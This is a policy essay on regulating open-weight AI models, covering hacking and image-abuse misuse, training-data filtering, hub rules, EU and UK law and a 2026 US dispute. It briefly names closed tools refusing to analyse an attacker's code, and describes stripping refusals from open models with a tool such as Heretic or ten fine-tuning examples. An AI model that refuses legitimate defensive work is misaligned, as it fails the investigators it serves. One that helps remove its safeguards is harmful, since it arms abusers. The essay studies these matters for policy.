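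GLM-5.3 has also made one kind of attack cheap. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the fix can work out the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The second argument is that an obstacle can be worthwhile even if experts get past it. For example, 1,000 unskilled people and 10 experts might all want to do harm, and an obstacle might stop 900 of the unskilled people but none of the experts. If each expert does 20 times as much harm as an unskilled person, total harm falls by 75 percent. If each expert does 1,000 times as much, it falls by only 8 percent. The argument is strong for fake nude images, which many people make, and weaker for attacks that only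 a few people could carry out. MacCarthy compares the objection that bad actors will get the weights anyway to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have still improved public safety around the world.

The comparison with guns is imperfect, because a gun dealer who breaks the law arms one customer at a time, while an expert who removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result makes it available to everyone. Measures meant to stop unskilled people therefore have to limit the spread of finished models as well as the spread of the skills needed to make them. Because a release can't be undone, there is reason to be careful beforehand, but condemning hobbyists who later use the weights does nothing to reverse it.

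### What defenders would lose

The best argument against restriction is that it would take the same tools away from people who defend computers. In the summer of 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web reports that American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so investigators used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Safeguards against malicious code can also block people trying to understand it. People who run a model locally can remove those safeguards, which is one reason security professionals want "uncensored" models.

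Closed models can also disappear without warning. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The shutdown would not have affected a hospital that used an open model.

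Moonshot also says that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that professionals need open models for sensitive data and authorized security tests.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts that wide access favours defenders. In a statement published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case. Lee's Firefox result is a smaller example of the same problem, because users were still exposed after defenders had written the fix. But Amodei presents this as a question to be tested, and in software, unlike in biology, a defender can use the same model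 to find a flaw first.

Nathan Lambert, who has long argued for open models, reconsidered their cyber risks after a wave of critical software flaws in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he suggests that the reported strain on emergency security teams "seems like the system working", because people were rushing to patch the internet. But the event is very recent, and a surge in disclosed flaws could mean that defenders are finding more of them, that attackers are, or both.

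The argument that defenders need access applies only to models with a defensive use. For tools that make fake nude images of strangers, the only defenders who need access are the few researchers who build detectors. A policy on image abuse can therefore be much stricter than a policy on hacking skills without hindering defenders much.

### Whom each measure affects

Under the break-even condition, the best measures make many harmful people quit and few move elsewhere. Nobody has compared the measures below in a trial, so the entries are inferences from what has happened on model hubs and in other communities.

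| Measure | Whom it deters | Whom it displaces | Effect on observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material before release | People who can't supply the missing knowledge | Few, though some may choose another open model | None |
| Hub rules | Casual users, and makers who want an audience | Committed makers and collectors | Lower for whatever moves |
| Gated downloads | The merely curious | People who want to stay anonymous | Higher at the hub, lower for ungated copies |
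| Shared records of banned files | People who re-upload exact copies | Collectors, towards private archives | Higher across hubs |
| Offences tied to a harmful purpose | Sellers and makers with something to lose | Determined abusers | Police can investigate, but makers disguise their purpose |
| Limits on corporate hosting | Anyone who can't run a large model at home | Customers who can rent computers abroad | Lower if they do |
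| A ban on open weights | Companies, universities and law-abiding hobbyists | Everyone who keeps using the weights | Lowest |

### Removing dangerous material before release

Moonshot tried the first of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks it practised on for rewards, while trying to preserve its general coding ability. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

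The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so failures doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Moonshot measured 85.7 percent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. An attacker who found the new Kimi a little weak could download that model instead. Filtering by one developer keeps that developer from making things worse, but most developers of leading open models would have to filter to reduce what attackers can do.

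Hacking may also be the hardest subject to filter out of training data, because a model that learns to write secure code learns a good deal about how insecure code fails. Casper and colleagues describe this as an open question. Filtering has worked better in biology, where several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous topics by leaving whole areas of science out of the training data. One team's filter used less than 1 percent of the model's training compute but discarded many harmless documents. Another team found that filtering did not work on gpt-oss. Filtering does little to change simple tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests, so it does not replace training a model to refuse them.

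Filtering harmful material out of the training data is harder for a hobbyist to undo than training the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, and a tool such as Heretic can remove the refusals with one command. If the model never learned the material, somebody has to collect it and train the model on it. Casper and colleagues report that models trained on filtered data resist attempts to restore the harmful knowledge with a few examples, though enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard.

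Filtering also carries no stigma. A hobbyist who trains a model on pictures of hanbok or on te reo Māori would never notice that material on viruses had been removed, so they would have no reason to leave a hub. Security researchers do lose something, and they are the hobbyists most likely to switch to a rival model.

### Hub rules, gates and records of banned files

Hub rules limit the spread of harmful models, as Civitai's ban on models of real people probably did, but determined users will save copies. A host can reduce this problem by basing its rules on what a model does instead of how its maker describes it, so that makers gain nothing by choosing a blander name. The AI Forensics prototype for detecting undressing tools shows how a host could enforce such a rule.

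A gated download requires users to accept conditions, give contact details or wait for approval before they get the file. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, goes further and proposes a tiered system in which a risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. The report found no commonly adopted standard for this decision. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how the upper tiers might work, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict medical databases.

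A gate gives the host or developer a list of who downloaded the model, which they wouldn't otherwise have. But it no longer controls who has the model once an approved person shares a copy. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them on 4chan. Gates therefore work better for specialized models that few people want than for models in high demand. A gate at the hub can also push away people with harmless reasons for privacy, such as the creator who worried about being seen on Civitai at all.

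Hosts could make it harder for removed models to reappear by sharing records of what they have removed. Websites and charities already do this for child abuse images. They share a list of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from known images, so that any participating site can check uploads without holding the images themselves. Model files have fingerprints too, and users could search an archive of Civitai's deleted models by fingerprint. Hugging Face could have looked for the same files if Civitai had given it a list of their fingerprints.

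An ordinary fingerprint changes completely if a single number in the file changes, so a collector could evade the record by compressing the model or altering one weight. The record would need an entry for every compressed copy, or a way to recognize related models by comparing their weights, a problem that Casper and colleagues consider unsolved. The hosts would also have to keep the record confidential, because people could use a public one to find banned models. They would need an appeals process too, since one mistaken entry could remove a harmless model from every large hub on the same day. There appears to be no shared record of banned models with published results, so its effect on displacement is unknown. A record would still be a sensible first step for models of identifiable children, because hardly anyone disputes that ban.

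### Offences tied to a harmful purpose

A law against a harmful purpose leaves most hobbyists alone, whatever tools they use. In December 2026, the European Commission announced that a ban on "nudification" apps under the EU's AI Act had taken effect on December 2. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The Act exempts much free and open-source software from its duties, but not from its list of prohibited practices, so giving away an undressing tool under an open licence should be no defence. The Act's duties generally do not extend to people who use AI privately, so it will mostly affect those who supply the tools. A pupil who uses such a tool on a classmate's picture at home comes under ordinary criminal law, which varies by country.

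The UK's Crime and Policing legislation, introduced in 2025, targets image generators made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply one is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. A general image model remains lawful even though somebody could misuse it, because it wasn't made or adapted for that purpose, but a LoRA trained on abuse images is illegal even if it never leaves the maker's computer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making such images, so the offence covers the right activity.

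The US Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It gives victims a remedy whichever model was used, but only after the harm has begun.

Purpose can be hard to prove. A maker can call an undressing tool a "clothing editor", and the same model might be useful to a costume designer. Prosecutors would need evidence from advertising, training data or messages, which is harder to get if the maker moves to a foreign site, as the closure of Backpage showed. Still, little visibility is lost for child abuse material, because most people who make it were already hiding. More is lost for sexual images of adults, whose makers have often worked in the open with public download counts. By early December the EU ban had applied for only a few days, too short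 a time to show where makers would go.

### Why hobbyists fall below the EU threshold

The AI Act also places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, such as documenting how they trained the model and following copyright law. Somebody who modifies another company's model could in principle take on the same duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold based on compute, the number of calculations that training requires. A modifier counts as a provider if

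compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the guidelines use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Even then, the duties cover only the modification.

A hobbyist can't come close to the threshold. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. A model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would have needed about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold, a third of that, at 2.4 × 10²³. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the model on 10 million fragments, the equivalent of several dozen novels, uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷. On a graphics card that sustains 50 trillion operations a second, that takes under three hours, while reaching the threshold would take about 150 years.

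So the rule creates no paperwork that might drive hobbyists away, but it also has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undermine a model's safeguards, and calls the result a regulatory blind spot. Lowering the threshold would be a poor remedy because it would cover every translator long before it covered someone working with ten examples. Laws about purpose, like the ban on nudification apps, are better suited to this gap because they apply to modifications of any size.

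### Hosting limits and bans

Companies that rent out computers are another point of control. MacCarthy argues that a person who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but also sees firms that provide access to models as a point of control. Khawam thinks controls can work after a model is published only at "the right chokepoints".

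This is more convincing for large models than for small ones. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it would take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than 400 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter model that fits on a gaming card. Very few hobbyists could run it at home, let alone fine-tune it, so a rule requiring cloud companies to check who runs dangerous models would affect most people who wanted to misuse it. The rule would do nothing about a LoRA for an image model. The protection also weakens as efficiency improves. Gomes cites a study in which the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

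Of the possible measures, a ban on open weights would affect the most people and deter the most harmless users for each harmful one. Universities and companies would stop first, then hobbyists with jobs to lose. A writer for Tech Policy Press expects broad export limits to reduce visibility into where models go, and a writer for Just Security notes that such limits do little about domestic misuse. Neither offers measurements. A ban would affect future releases more than the millions of model files already in circulation.

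### The American dispute of 2026

The United States came closest to such a ban in July 2026, after Kimi K3 approached the performance of American models at a much lower price. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes several options that Trump administration officials had considered. The strongest was to put Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have blocked Americans from using their technology without a licence. Milder options included security warnings and limits on government purchases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions for distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which he called theft.

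On July 24, companies led by Nvidia published an open letter against restricting open weights. In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse" but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They want the government to regulate demonstrated harms and to pay for shared tools and tests. CrowdStrike signed the letter, and its chief executive later criticized models stripped of their safeguards. A company can consistently defend open weights and object to what some people do with them.

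OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic shared concerns about open models. It also reported that David Sacks, an administration adviser, warned of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

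Amodei replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would shield companies like his from competition but do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

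Techdirt (2026) accused Amodei of opposing a ban while supporting conditions that would make good open models hard to produce. If testing catches dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, it argued, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and mainly hurts cheaper rivals. That objection is sound for misuse, but Amodei defends the crackdown mostly as a way to stop an authoritarian state from catching up militarily, which testing would not do. Techdirt also worried that mandatory testing would become an expensive formality that only large firms can afford. That depends on the exemption for less capable models, and Amodei supports one that would cover start-ups and universities. Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has released no open ones, while Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models.

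MacCarthy took a position between them in August. He called a ban on all open models "a terrible idea" but objected that the administration's new voluntary safety review apparently left them out. He would ban individual models that failed the review.

The strongest option was to list Chinese companies. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US administration seemed certain to list some. By mid-October it had listed none for distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, and the American response consisted of purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for domestic open models. China proposed export controls of its own that would cover AI tools for generating malware.

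Later that month, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposed a safe harbour for AI companies, which had asked Congress for protection from antitrust limits on agreements between competitors so that they could cooperate against security threats. Companies that accepted the protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give hobbyists a steady supply of independently evaluated base models. The value of the evaluations would depend on whether they also covered versions with the safeguards removed, as Casper and colleagues recommend, because a hobbyist may be using such a version within days of release.

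None of these proposals is aimed at hobbyists, but hobbyists would still be affected because most of what they can do depends on which base models companies publish. Deciding which models to release also avoids most of the stigma that comes from judging the people who download them.

### Reporting, testing and community codes

The remaining proposals would give hobbyists reasons to stay in contact. The simplest is a reporting channel, run by a neutral body that would pass cases to the host, the developer or the police. A hobbyist could use it to report that a popular model readily produces sexual images of children, or that a member of a private group is building an extortion tool. The body would have to accept anonymous reports and say in advance what it does with names, so that people who distrust officials would use it. It would also have to tell reporters what happened, because people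 stop reporting when they hear nothing back.

Hosts face a hard case when someone reports a problem with their own model. If the host responds by closing the account, others will learn to keep quiet. If it promises immunity, abusers may file reports to avoid being punished. A workable rule might protect people who report the problem before anyone complains and withdraw the file, unless the file was plainly made for abuse.

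Hubs have buttons for reporting a model, but no reporting channel designed for hobbyists appears to have published results. The nearest precedent is a competition that OpenAI opened in August 2025. Like a bug bounty, it offered outsiders credit and $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws, in this case in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. But it covered only one model, from a company that wanted the reports, and the maker of an "uncensored" copy has no security team to read them.

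Testing needs legal protection because some tests are themselves crimes. Someone who tests whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit an offence by doing so. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception that would let authorized developers and child protection groups run such tests. The exception leaves hobbyists out, which is sound for the worst material because amateurs should not experiment with it. For other risks, such as malware, a broader protection might follow the American policy on good-faith security research. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other researchers asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who tested their models in good faith. That promise matters less for a model run at home, because no company can suspend its user. Hobbyists who test models at home need protection from prosecutors and from model hubs that might mistake a published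 test for an attack.

A community code is the cheapest measure but probably the weakest if nothing backs it. Rocketry's safety codes were backed by access to launch fields and motors. A hub could give makers who follow its code free storage, computing time or higher search rankings, and withdraw these benefits from those who break it. The benefits would appeal most to makers who want an audience, whose work also reaches the most users.

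The code would have a better chance if it began by requiring credit for earlier work, which hobbyist groups already enforce. A rule that every model must list its base model, training data and earlier contributors would support that norm and let researchers trace where a harmful model came from. Makers could then add results from a few standard tests, such as whether an image model will undress a person in a photograph. No hobbyist community appears to have tried such a code with independent checks. A hub could test it by offering the rewards to a random half of the makers who applied, then comparing the two groups' models a year later and counting how many makers had left each group.
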